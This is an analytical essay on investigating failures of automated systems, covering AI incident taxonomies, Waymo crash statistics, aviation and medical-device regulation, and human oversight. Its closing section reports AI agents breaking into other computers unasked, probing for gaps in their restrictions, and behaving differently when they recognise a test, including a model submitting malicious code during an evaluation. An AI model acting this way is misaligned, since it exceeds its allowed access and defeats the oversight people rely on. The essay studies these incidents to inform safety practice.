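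News reports rarely explain why a system failed. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) proposes a way to infer the technical causes. Its taxonomy, called Goals, Methods and Failures, records what the system was for, how it worked and what went wrong. An annotator marks each label as "known", meaning nearly certain, or "potential", meaning more likely than not.

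They demonstrate it on incident 72. In October 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian builder after Facebook's translation software, which had learned from data, turned his caption "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. The labelling goes like this:

1. The news reports say that the software was translating, so the annotator can label the goal as translation with near certainty.
2. The annotator looks up earlier translation incidents in the database and asks experts how such software usually works. This suggests a method, such as a type of neural network, which stays "potential" unless a report confirms it.
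3. The annotator looks up what went wrong in incidents with the same goal and method, and again asks experts. Too few training examples in the man's dialect would be a plausible "potential" cause.

The annotator also links each label to the passage that supports it and explains the reasoning, so that others can check it. This is a sensible way to handle poor evidence, and it shows which labels are guesses. By late 2022, the researchers had labelled 41 incidents, about an eighth of the database at the time. Slightly over half the labels were only "potential". Each incident had 3.8 technical causes on average, with nothing to show which mattered most.

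The method could distort later statistics because earlier guesses can influence later ones. If annotators guess that unrepresentative training data caused the first few translation failures, the next annotator will see those labels and be more inclined to guess the same. After fifty incidents, unrepresentative data could look like the leading cause of translation failures even though nobody had examined a training set.

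The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy also covers only technical causes. According to press reports at the time, no Arabic-speaking officer read the builder's post before the arrest. An accident board would probably have made that one of its main findings, but the taxonomy has no label for it. Pittaras and McGregor plan to add other perspectives, including human factors.

The MIT researchers' taxonomy records whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after release. Another, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, classifies the harm itself, for example as physical injury or financial loss. The AI Incident Database hosts all of these taxonomies, on the reasonable assumption that people can classify the same event differently. However, Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied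 any of them to the whole database, so nobody can use it to calculate what share of recorded incidents had a given cause. The labelled incidents are not a random sample either, since Pittaras and McGregor began with roughly the first tenth of the entries.

### Recalls and crash reports

Regulators can require companies to report failures, which removes most of the dependence on journalists. Medical device manufacturers, for example, have to tell the FDA when they recall a product to reduce a health risk. In 2025 Branden Lee and colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* that manufacturers had recalled 60 of the 950 AI-enabled devices the FDA had authorised by November 2024. They issued 182 recalls, about 43% of them within a year of authorisation.

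The other 94% of devices may also have faults, because a company can recall a device for a fault only after someone notices it, and people have fewer chances to notice faults in a device that few hospitals use. A device with several recalls may just have many users and a careful manufacturer. Some AI-enabled devices are entire scanners, so a recall may have nothing to do with the AI. Recall counts don't give a failure rate without the number of patients each device examined.

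The size of a recall can also be misleading. Waymo's recall over school buses covered 3,067 cars because they all ran the same software, whether or not they had driven past a bus.

For automated cars, a federal rule called the Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes since 2021. Until June 2025 it covered almost any physical contact, however slight. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, worked through the reports for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. They started with every report on highly automated cars from July 2021 to December 2024:

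| What they counted | Number left |
|---|---|
| Reports that companies submitted | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, without duplicate reports | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation in use | 736 |
| Crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police | 159 |
| Those with no human driver in the car | 105 |
| Those involving Waymo's cars | 64 |

Many of the duplicates arose because two companies had to report the same crash. General Motors, for example, filed a second report for each of Cruise's. The researchers did not consider some incidents to be crashes, such as cars running over small debris or being struck by the arm of a parking gate.

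Human drivers seldom call the police about a scratched bumper, so a fair comparison has to leave out equally minor crashes of automated cars. In the fourth step, the three researchers therefore read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known name. They disregarded the cost of repairs, because a light knock can break a sensor and leave an automated car needing a tow. At least two of the three had to agree. As a check, they looked for signs that the police had been involved, and found them in 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest.

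The remaining 41 driverless crashes all involved Cruise's cars. In 2023 Cruise had 38 such crashes and Waymo had 16, but these counts alone don't show whose cars were more dangerous. Waymo publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human driver, while the other companies publish little or nothing.

### How much a clean record proves

Even when the exposure is known, a system that has never failed may have a substantial risk of failure. A simple calculation shows how large that risk could be.

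Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and that one use does not affect the next. The chance of getting through *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

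*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 uses without a failure, it gives a bound of 3%, close to the exact 2.95%. The Therac-25 had treated about 500 patients at Tyler before the first accident there, which ruled out only risks above 3/500, or about one in 170. No hospital would knowingly accept that high a risk of a massive overdose.

The same rule applies to miles driven. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver up to the end of 2024. The upper bound is 3 divided by 50 million, or six fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Over the same years and in the same urban areas, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. Waymo's result was therefore compatible with a fatal crash rate almost three times the human rate.

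Over 50 million miles, human drivers would have been involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes on average, with a one in three chance of none. Waymo would have needed about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower than theirs.

Waymo's record did not stay free of fatal crashes for that long. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and a person in another car died. The Waymo car did not cause the crash, but it counts because the figures for human drivers also include every vehicle involved, regardless of fault. After one fatal crash the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and after two it becomes 6.3. Waymo says its cars have not driven far enough for a separate comparison of fatal crashes.

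### Waymo's cars and human drivers

Less severe crashes are common enough to compare. The table shows crashes per million miles from the IIHS study, which runs to the end of 2024, and from Waymo's own analysis of 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Both leave out motorways.

| Source and type of crash | Waymo's cars | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS: reportable to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
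| IIHS: any injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
| Waymo: any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo: an airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Waymo: serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo counts a serious injury only once a police report confirms it, so the three could rise slightly. Even if the number doubled, the difference would be far too large to be due to chance.

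The human crash rates used for comparison with Waymo's count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, police across the United States recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's rate includes every Waymo car in a crash, so comparing it with the 1.9 figure would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

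The choice of human drivers to compare with matters more. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo's is higher partly because it assumes that drivers don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, which raises its benchmark by almost half. Geography probably explains most of the remaining gap. The IIHS figure is an average for the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places where Waymo's cars did not drive. Waymo used figures for the counties it serves and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be crowded and have more crashes.

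Waymo's benchmark is probably closer to the driving its cars do, but it also makes the company look better. A deliberately harsh check is to compare Waymo's own injury rate in San Francisco, 0.67, with the IIHS figure for human drivers. Waymo's rate is still 47% lower. The same mismatched comparison gives reductions of 50% in Los Angeles and 58% in Phoenix. These numbers are rough because the periods differ, but Waymo evidently has an advantage under either benchmark, though its size varies.

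The evidence is less independent than the number of studies suggests. Waymo's employees developed the company's method, though they published it in peer-reviewed journals. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re collaborated on another comparison, based on insurance claims. Two of the three IIHS researchers had written a checklist for such studies with Waymo staff, and Waymo quotes the institute's chief research officer on its website under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". Waymo's own analysis and the IIHS study both rely on the company's mileage figures and crash reports.

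This doesn't mean the results are wrong. NHTSA can punish false reports, and Waymo publishes its data so that others can repeat the calculations. But Cruise did submit a false report, so it would be better if regulators collected the mileage themselves. Teoh and colleagues recommend mandatory mileage reports by month and location. They also think that reading crash descriptions by hand will soon be impractical, because an analysis covering only six more months included nearly 50% more incidents. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also calls for better federal monitoring.

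Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped. Both benchmarks come from the same cities, so this is mainly a reason not to expect the same results elsewhere. The cars may also have easier routes within those cities. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody has published a breakdown of miles by speed limit, so it is hard to tell how much this matters.

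Almost half of the Waymo cars in those crashes had nobody inside to injure, which makes the injury rates look better. This does not affect the airbag figures, which show the same 82% reduction. Newer cars cannot explain much of the difference either. Waymo reports that in the insurance study its injury claims were 92% lower than those of human drivers in general and 90% lower than those of people driving recent models.

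The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The comparison shows what happens when Waymo's cars replace typical driving, which is the right question for a city deciding whether to allow them. It doesn't show that they drive as well as a sober, attentive person. The cars reduce crashes only if they replace other driving. Because their injury crash rate is 82% lower, they could drive five miles for every human mile they replaced and still cause fewer injury crashes, but a ride that replaces a walk adds to the risk.

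Some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete, according to Hawkins (2026). One clear gap is that crash rates leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

### One error across a whole fleet

Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video". This is good advice for judging overall risk, but a video can show a specific fault that the overall rate does not show.

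Suppose a driverless fleet has 180 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 1,000. Suppose also that 20 of the 180 happen because the fleet's software misjudges one kind of roadworks, where human drivers would have had five crashes. The fleet then has 82% fewer injury crashes overall but four times as many at those roadworks. A regulator can welcome the overall reduction and still demand a repair to protect people working on those roads.

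The IIHS results contain a milder example. Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, but its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher. There were only three such crashes, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. Despite the very good average, these data could not rule out a serious problem for cyclists. Waymo's longer record has since largely removed that doubt, with nine crashes that injured cyclists where human drivers would have had 65.

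Shared software also changes how errors are distributed. Imagine that cars meet an unfamiliar temporary sign 1,000 times. If each human driver independently has a 2% chance of misreading it, there will be about 20 errors, and almost certainly between 5 and 35. If the cars are driverless and their software has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that makes every car misread the sign, the expected number of errors is only ten, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 1,000. The fleet's good record before the sign appeared would not help predict which.

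Shared software has an advantage over human drivers because one update can correct every car. This works only if the update fixes the general fault, which the first repairs to KataGo and to Waymo's handling of school buses did not.

To find such faults in time, a company or regulator has to count how often the cars encounter each difficult situation as well as how often they fail in it. Hundreds of millions of miles may include only a few hundred encounters with a rare situation. If a fleet has handled 300 of them without an error, its failure rate could still be as high as one in 100, by the rule of three. Even that estimate is too optimistic if most of the encounters were at the same few places, because cars with the same software tend to handle the same scene in the same way. The count also has to restart after an update that changes how the cars respond, because the earlier encounters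 tested different software.

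## How findings changed the rules in each domain

The people who establish why an automated system failed can seldom change the rules themselves. Accident boards make recommendations, commissions write reports and researchers publish papers, but a regulator or parliament decides what to do. The resulting rule may address a different cause from the one the investigators found. It is also hard to tell whether a rule works, because most of these failures were already rare, and a few years without another is weak evidence that the rule prevented one.

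### The six recommendations after Tempe

NTSB (2019) sent out its recommendations on the Uber crash that December. Their fates so far are these:

| Recipient | What the board asked for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | make companies that test automated cars submit a safety self-assessment | declined, still open |
| NHTSA | evaluate the assessments, including how companies monitor operators | declined, still open |
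| Arizona | make developers apply to test, with a plan for crash risks and inattentive operators | no reply by February 2021, no closure listed since |
| Arizona | have experts review each application before granting a permit | no reply by February 2021, no closure listed since |
| Association of state vehicle officials | tell the states about the crash and encourage them to do the same | closed as acceptable, December 2020 |
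| Uber | finish setting up a safety management system | closed in April 2024, after Uber had sold the division |

In its reply, NHTSA (2020) argued that it was too early to require such assessments because developers had not agreed on how to judge them. It promised to reconsider once there was more agreement and asked the board to class its response as acceptable, but the board classed it as unacceptable.

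NHTSA had a point, because a form is of little use if nobody can evaluate it. The NTSB had seen this in Las Vegas, where a driverless shuttle had a minor crash on its first day in 2017. The shuttle's operator had assured NHTSA that a trained attendant would always be in a position to take control, but the attendant could not easily reach the manual controller, according to the NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021). However, NHTSA's argument doesn't apply to everything the NTSB wanted. Regulators can ask whether a company monitors its operators without an agreed measure of safe driving, and at Uber the answer would have revealed poor oversight.

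The self-assessments are still voluntary. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* adds that NHTSA does not evaluate them and that many lack meaningful safety information. In April 2020 the board also asked NHTSA to consider school buses when it examined the assessments, and NHTSA still lists that request as open. Five years later Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses in Austin. An evaluator might have asked Waymo beforehand what would prevent this, though nobody can know whether the answer would have exposed the fault.

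In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot crashed fatally in Williston, Florida, on a type of road for which Tesla had not designed the system. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) asked NHTSA to check that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they are meant for. NHTSA replied that it had no plans to develop a method for doing so. In March 2019 another Tesla driver died in very similar circumstances in Delray Beach, Florida, and the NTSB listed NHTSA's inaction as a contributing factor. That may be a little harsh, since a federal vehicle rule begun in late 2017 might well not have been in force by then. Tesla could have acted much faster with a software update. The NTSB had asked it to act, but Tesla held that the driver decides where Autopilot is appropriate.

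NHTSA now wants to define the driving skills an automated car must have and the tests to measure them. It aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). In 2020 NHTSA gave the lack of an agreed measure as its reason, and these tests would provide one. They would have been relevant to Uber's software, which could not predict where a jaywalker was going, but would not have addressed the lack of a second operator in the car. NHTSA is also removing rules written for human drivers, such as the one requiring a brake pedal, which is reasonable for a car that nobody will ever drive by hand.

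### Crash reporting since 2021

NHTSA did adopt one important rule after these crashes, the Standing General Order of June 2021, which makes companies report crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company has five days to report a crash if the system was on at any time in the last 30 seconds before it and

- someone died or went to hospital
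- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car
- an airbag inflated
- a tow truck had to remove a vehicle, if the system was automated driving and not driver assistance.

Companies report less serious crashes of automated cars monthly, mostly those that cause more than $1,000 in damage. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

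The 2025 amendment made the order less demanding. Previously, companies had to report almost any contact by an automated car, as well as crashes of driver-assisted cars that ended only in a tow. The amendment also lets one company report on behalf of several, which should prevent many of the duplicates that Teoh and colleagues had to remove. A fall in reports after June 2025 would therefore not mean the cars had become safer.

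NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not address what the NTSB found at Uber, because the NTSB wanted someone to examine a company's precautions before testing and the order produces information after a crash. Before the order existed, the NTSB had called NHTSA's reliance on finding defects "misguided because it relies on waiting for problems to occur". The order also defines a crash as a physical impact, so Waymo didn't have to report passing a school bus without hitting anyone, and NHTSA learnt of that problem from a video.

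The order has succeeded in making information public. The insurance institute's comparison of driverless cars with human drivers would hardly have been possible without it. The order also gave NHTSA grounds to penalise Cruise for leaving the dragging of a pedestrian out of two reports. NHTSA discovered the omission by asking for the video. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million and to report its mileage, software updates and traffic violations, which together would have let NHTSA calculate rates. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business about ten weeks later, so the agreement had little effect. No other company has to report its mileage under the order.

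Companies also report late, or not at all. In October 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* asked Tesla about numerous crashes it had reported several months or more after they happened. Sometimes a manufacturer doesn't know about a crash. After investigating two fatal crashes involving Ford's driver-assistance system, the NTSB pointed out in 2026 that no federal rule makes these systems record data in a crash, so manufacturers often lack the information the order calls for. The Office of Senator Markey warned NHTSA that Tesla's automatic reporting receives nothing if the crash destroys the car's data link. The worst crashes would then be the most likely to go unreported. The NTSB had asked the Department of Transportation in 2017 to define what data cars should record. In 2026 it closed that request as "Unacceptable Action/Superseded" and made a new one.

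Unlike most other rules, a recall lets NHTSA check afterward whether the remedy worked, as it is now doing with Waymo's school bus update.

### Aircraft certification and confidential reports

The US Congress reformed aircraft certification through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, 21 months after the second 737 MAX crash. Several parts of the act match particular findings. A manufacturer now has to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, as MCAS could. The FAA may not delegate approval of a new critical feature to the manufacturer's employees until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond. The act also prohibits managers from interfering with the employees who do this work. Manufacturers must have a safety management system, a requirement the FAA put into a rule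 in 2024.

Congress softened one requirement before it could take effect. From the end of 2022, the act required newly certified aircraft to have a modern system for prioritising cockpit warnings. Boeing had not finished certifying two further versions of the MAX by then, and argued that pilots would be worse off if versions of the same aircraft had different warning systems. Congress exempted both, on condition that Boeing add other safety improvements to all MAX aircraft.

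It's too early to say whether the act has made new designs safer. Even a MAX fleet with no further crashes would be weak evidence. By the rule of three, it would take 7.5 to 9 million flights without a fatal crash to show that an aircraft is safer than the worldwide average of one per 2.5 to 3 million, and the redesign of MCAS could equally explain such a record. There is better evidence on the pressure that Boeing's employees were under. In February 2024, an expert panel set up by the act reported that a reorganisation at Boeing had reduced, but not eliminated, opportunities for retaliation against employees.

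Aviation had an older way of learning about problems before a crash. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood how low they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about the incident.

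The FAA responded with a programme for reporting such mistakes, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports. It removes the names before anyone else sees the reports. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but accidents and crimes do not qualify. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports. They can't be used to calculate how often mistakes happen, since nobody knows how many pilots kept quiet, but a single report can be enough to reveal a confusing chart.

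Someone still has to act on the reports. In November 2018, between the two MAX crashes, an airline captain used the reporting system to complain that the aircraft's flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient", but the aircraft kept flying until March 2019.

### The trading rule that Knight broke

Existing rules already covered the failure behind Knight Capital's losses. The SEC had adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and most of it had been in force for a year when Knight's router malfunctioned. The rule requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders above preset limits before they reach an exchange, and a broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. According to the SEC, Knight's certificate for 2012 stated only that the firm had processes in place to comply.

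Knight needed an automatic limit, so the rule addressed the cause very well. The rule's weakness was that it let each firm judge its own controls. This is partly justified, because a limit that suits a large broker would be useless at a small one. But an examiner who had asked Knight to demonstrate what happened when an account passed its $2 million limit would probably have found the fault in an afternoon.

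In November 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity, which requires exchanges, clearing houses and large trading platforms to test their systems, report serious faults to the SEC and review their controls every year. The SEC cited the Knight failure as one reason for the rule, but the rule does not cover ordinary brokers' order routers, such as the one that failed at Knight. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending the rule to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

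A case in London suggests that hard limits work better than warnings a user can dismiss. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Automatic blocks stopped $255 billion of it. For the rest, the trader saw a pop-up window with 711 lines of warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and dismissed it. The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

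### Medical devices that change after approval

The Therac-25 accidents exposed a gap in the reporting rules, which did not require hospitals to tell the FDA about injuries. Congress closed it with the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, which requires hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. But a hospital can report only the problems it recognises, and the staff at Yakima had believed the manufacturer's assurance that the machine could not have burned their patient. Manufacturers still file the great majority of reports.

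The developer of a learned model may want to retrain it every few months, but under the ordinary rules a significant change to a device needs a new application. Since December 2022 the law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. For example, the maker of an eye-screening program could plan to add a new type of camera, promise to test the retrained program on 1,000 photographs from it, and release the update only if sensitivity stays above 90%. If the update passes, the manufacturer needs no further permission.

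Retraining under an approved plan is a sensible response to the finding that a model can do well on familiar cameras and badly on a new one. It would not help with a badly chosen target, because a developer could follow the plan perfectly and keep retraining a sepsis model to predict bills instead of sepsis.

Monitoring of AI medical devices after sale is weaker. Manufacturers must report serious injuries and malfunctions, but there is no general duty to measure how accurate a device is at each hospital. The FDA suggested monitoring plans in draft guidance in January 2025, and that September it asked the public how to measure performance in real use. A missed case of sepsis rarely looks like a malfunction, so the existing reports will capture few such errors.

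Hospitals also use some software that the FDA never authorised, including Epic's sepsis model, which reached hundreds of them. In 2016 Congress exempted certain software that advises doctors, if they can review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on them. The FDA's 2022 guidance excluded sepsis alarms from this exemption, because a doctor has too little time to review an urgent alert. A separate federal rule has since required suppliers of certified medical records software to tell hospitals how they built and validated their predictive models. That came closer to what the Michigan researchers had found missing, but in December 2025 the health department proposed removing much of the requirement.

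### Reforms after the benefit scandals

The most effective Dutch reform was a change in how the courts interpreted the law, unrelated to algorithms. In October 2019, the country's highest administrative court abandoned the strict reading that had let the benefits office reclaim a family's entire childcare benefit over a small shortfall. That reading had caused most of the damage, and some of the judges had upheld it for years.

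The reforms aimed at algorithms have had less effect. In December 2022 the Dutch government opened a public register in which public bodies describe the algorithms they use, and in 2023 the data protection authority began coordinating the supervision of algorithms. Registration was voluntary for most bodies. When the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 government organisations in 2024, it found 433 AI systems, of which only 5% were in the register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. A register entry might have helped someone object to the use of citizenship in the childcare model, but only if the entry mentioned it, and the tax authority had given the regulator wrong answers about that use.

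European data protection law already limits decisions that a machine makes alone if they seriously affect someone. The Dutch model only chose whom staff should check, so the office could argue that a person made each decision. In December 2023 the EU's highest court narrowed that argument by ruling that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

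In Australia, the Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions, plain-language explanations of them, and a body to audit them. Such a body, if independent, might have stopped Robodebt. The government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle, in November 2023, and consulted on a framework a year later. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's privacy law must disclose in their privacy policies what personal information they use in significant automated decisions, though this requirement wouldn't have stopped Robodebt.

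The underlying problem appears to have persisted. In August 2025 Australia's Ombudsman reported that 964 jobseekers had unlawfully lost their benefits between April 2022 and July 2024. Parliament had changed the law to require officials to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling a payment, but the departments had not changed the automated process to match. The cancellations continued for a year after the Royal Commission reported.

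### Whether investigators should assign blame

Carl Macrae, who analysed the Tempe crash, thinks much of the response to AI failures starts from the wrong question. In *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* (2021), Macrae contrasts two approaches. "Blade runners", named after the film agents who hunt down rogue androids, look in secret for the faulty part or person and punish it for breaking a rule. "Tin kickers" are air crash investigators, who pick through wreckage. They look at the whole system, ask why people's actions made sense at the time, and involve everyone concerned while keeping control of the findings. They do not assign blame or liability.

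The practical argument against blame is that investigators need people to talk. A technician who expects to lose a career over a missed server has good reason to say little, and pilots reported far more freely to NASA than to the FAA. Blame also tends to end an inquiry early, because investigators who have found a careless operator are tempted not to look for other causes. Macrae relies mainly on aviation's safety record, which is excellent but also owes a lot to better engines, radar and training.

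Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate self-driving car incidents to reduce future risks. Their job does not include establishing blame or liability. The government plans to bring the whole act into force in the second half of 2027, so there are no results to judge yet.

The objection is that the injured and bereaved are owed more than lessons. Many relatives of the 346 people who died in the two MAX crashes wanted a criminal trial of Boeing. Prosecutors settled instead, and a judge dismissed the case in November 2025. The only person tried was a former Boeing test pilot, whom a jury acquitted in 2022. Victims of Robodebt had a similar complaint. The objection is also practical, because an investigation that never threatens anyone depends on people's good faith. Robodebt officials misled Cabinet and the Ombudsman, and a commission needed compulsory powers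 to obtain the documents.

Criminal courts may not admit testimony that an inquiry compelled people to give, so the same testimony can often be used to establish the truth or to convict someone, but not both.

It is probably best to give the jobs to different bodies, which is roughly what Britain has done. Its inspectors look for causes. A separate regulator can fine companies, and the act makes it a crime for them to withhold safety information or provide false information. Under a 2018 law, insurers compensate people injured by a car that was driving itself, and the victims don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. Punishing concealment, as NHTSA did with Cruise, even helps investigators by giving companies a reason to hand over the facts.

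Prosecutors charged Rafaela Vasquez with a crime after the National Transportation Safety Board named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash, even though safety investigations are separate from criminal ones. If investigators want to avoid blaming the last person who could have prevented an accident, they also need to word the cause carefully.

### Human oversight as a remedy

After most of these failures, somebody proposed adding a human supervisor or making the existing one pay more attention. But a person was already supervising in Tempe, at Tyler, in the Patriot batteries and on the MAX flight decks. By 2021 the National Transportation Safety Board had investigated the Tempe crash and four crashes of partly automated cars, and it found the driver distracted in all five. In the Las Vegas shuttle, the attendant was paying attention and still could not take over in time.

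The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said in March 2026 that "humans are poorly suited for automation monitoring tasks" (Shepardson, 2026). The board has still asked NHTSA to require systems that check whether drivers are watching the road. The two positions are consistent, since a camera could have noticed Vasquez looking down for 26 seconds. But a camera can only deal with inattention, and the crew that shot down the Tornado were attentive but lacked time and information.

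Remote staff are the newest form of oversight, and the public knows very little about how well it works. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their remote workers step in to help automated cars, and all seven refused to tell him, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the worker who wrongly told a Waymo car to ignore a school bus made a rare mistake or a common one.

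Human review can also make a good system worse. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who checks every decision catches half the errors but wrongly reverses 1% of the correct decisions. This prevents 50 errors and adds 999, so the total rises from 100 to 1,049. If the system got 10,000 decisions wrong, the same reviewer would prevent 5,000 errors and add only 900. Human review therefore helps most where the system is poor, and a rule requiring it everywhere will do harm in some places unless reviewers very rarely overturn correct decisions.

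The harm a mistake can cause depends on what the reviewer can do. The remote worker in Michigan could release the car from a safe stop at a school bus, so a mistake put children at risk. If the worker could only have kept the car waiting, a mistake would have delayed it by a few minutes. Rules could reasonably let one person stop a machine at any time but require a second source of evidence before anyone overrides a safe state.

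In public administration, manual review also limited the harm a bad rule could do, because officers worked too slowly to apply it to hundreds of thousands of people. A person who approves thousands of automated decisions a day would not restore that limit. A legislature that wants real review would have to specify how long reviewers spend on each case, what evidence they see besides the machine's output, and how often someone checks their decisions.

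## Whether the lessons carry over to general-purpose AI

A driverless taxi or a sepsis alarm does one job, while people give a general-purpose AI agent all kinds of tasks. Such an agent is a model, usually a large language model, that can run programs and use tools such as a web browser. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had taken actions nobody had asked for, including breaking into another company's computers. Readers can use these accounts to check how many of the causes found at Uber, Boeing and Knight Capital also appear in general-purpose AI.

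### The case for transfer

Kroll and colleagues think people exaggerate how new AI is. They list conditions that preceded older disasters and are familiar to anyone in the technology industry, such as constant rush, weak internal controls, and a culture where nobody wants to hear bad news. In many of those disasters, somebody knew about the hazard but the organisation did not act. These problems do not depend on whether the software follows rules or learns from data.

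Kroll and colleagues also argue that developers test the wrong thing. Benchmarks for accuracy, bias or "alignment" (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend) measure a component. These tests are necessary, but they don't establish safety, because accidents can come from the way sound components interact. A large model may look like one component, but Kroll and colleagues say it combines many parts and human choices. They favour making senior staff responsible for safety, rewarding habitual critics, and reviewing near misses honestly.

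The engineer Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, drew five lessons for AI in her 2023 *IEEE Spectrum* article *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. Automation moves human error from driving to programming. Its failures are hard to predict, as when a car brakes hard for no visible reason. Statistical estimates are no substitute for judgement in uncertain situations. Models need maintenance because the world changes after training. Finally, a machine affects the system around it, so a driverless taxi that stops when its software can't handle a situation may block a fire engine.

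The lesson about judgement holds up least well today. Waymo's cars now have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities, and the OpenAI agents described below found previously unknown security flaws. But greater ability has not made failures easier to predict. It may even have made them harder to predict, because an agent that can find solutions its developers did not think of can also fail in ways they did not expect.

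### What a general-purpose agent changes

Most of the methods in the earlier cases begin with a specification. The engineers of a driverless taxi can list the roads and weather it will encounter and ask what might go wrong in each. Nobody can write such a list for an agent whose tasks range from drafting contracts to repairing databases. External validation has the same problem because there is no fixed population of tasks to sample.

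Organisations can still limit an agent's access. An agent that can read one folder and has no internet connection works in a fairly narrow domain, however much it knows. Leveson's control model suits this approach because it starts from a hazard, such as private data leaving the company, and doesn't require a list of every way it could happen. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US government agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends giving agents only the access their task requires.

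This is good advice, but it depends on the limits holding. MCAS wrongly pushed the plane's nose down, but it never tried to bypass the pilots' cut-out switches. An AI agent stuck on a task may treat a restriction as an obstacle to get around. The agencies tell developers to design their security assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit its weaknesses.

That makes layers of defence less reliable than they look. Suppose a barrier has a gap that any one agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding. If 1,200 agents try independently, there is about a 70% chance that at least one finds it, and if that agent can tell the others, they can all get through. Kroll and colleagues had already objected to the assumption that holes in the barriers open at random, and in this case agents are actively looking for the holes.

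Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner during emissions tests because engineers had programmed them to, but a general-purpose model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In July 2026 an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that newer models attacked less often when the institute replayed the scenario, but also more often produced remarks that they were being tested. It is therefore unclear whether the newer models are safer or just better at recognising the institute's test.

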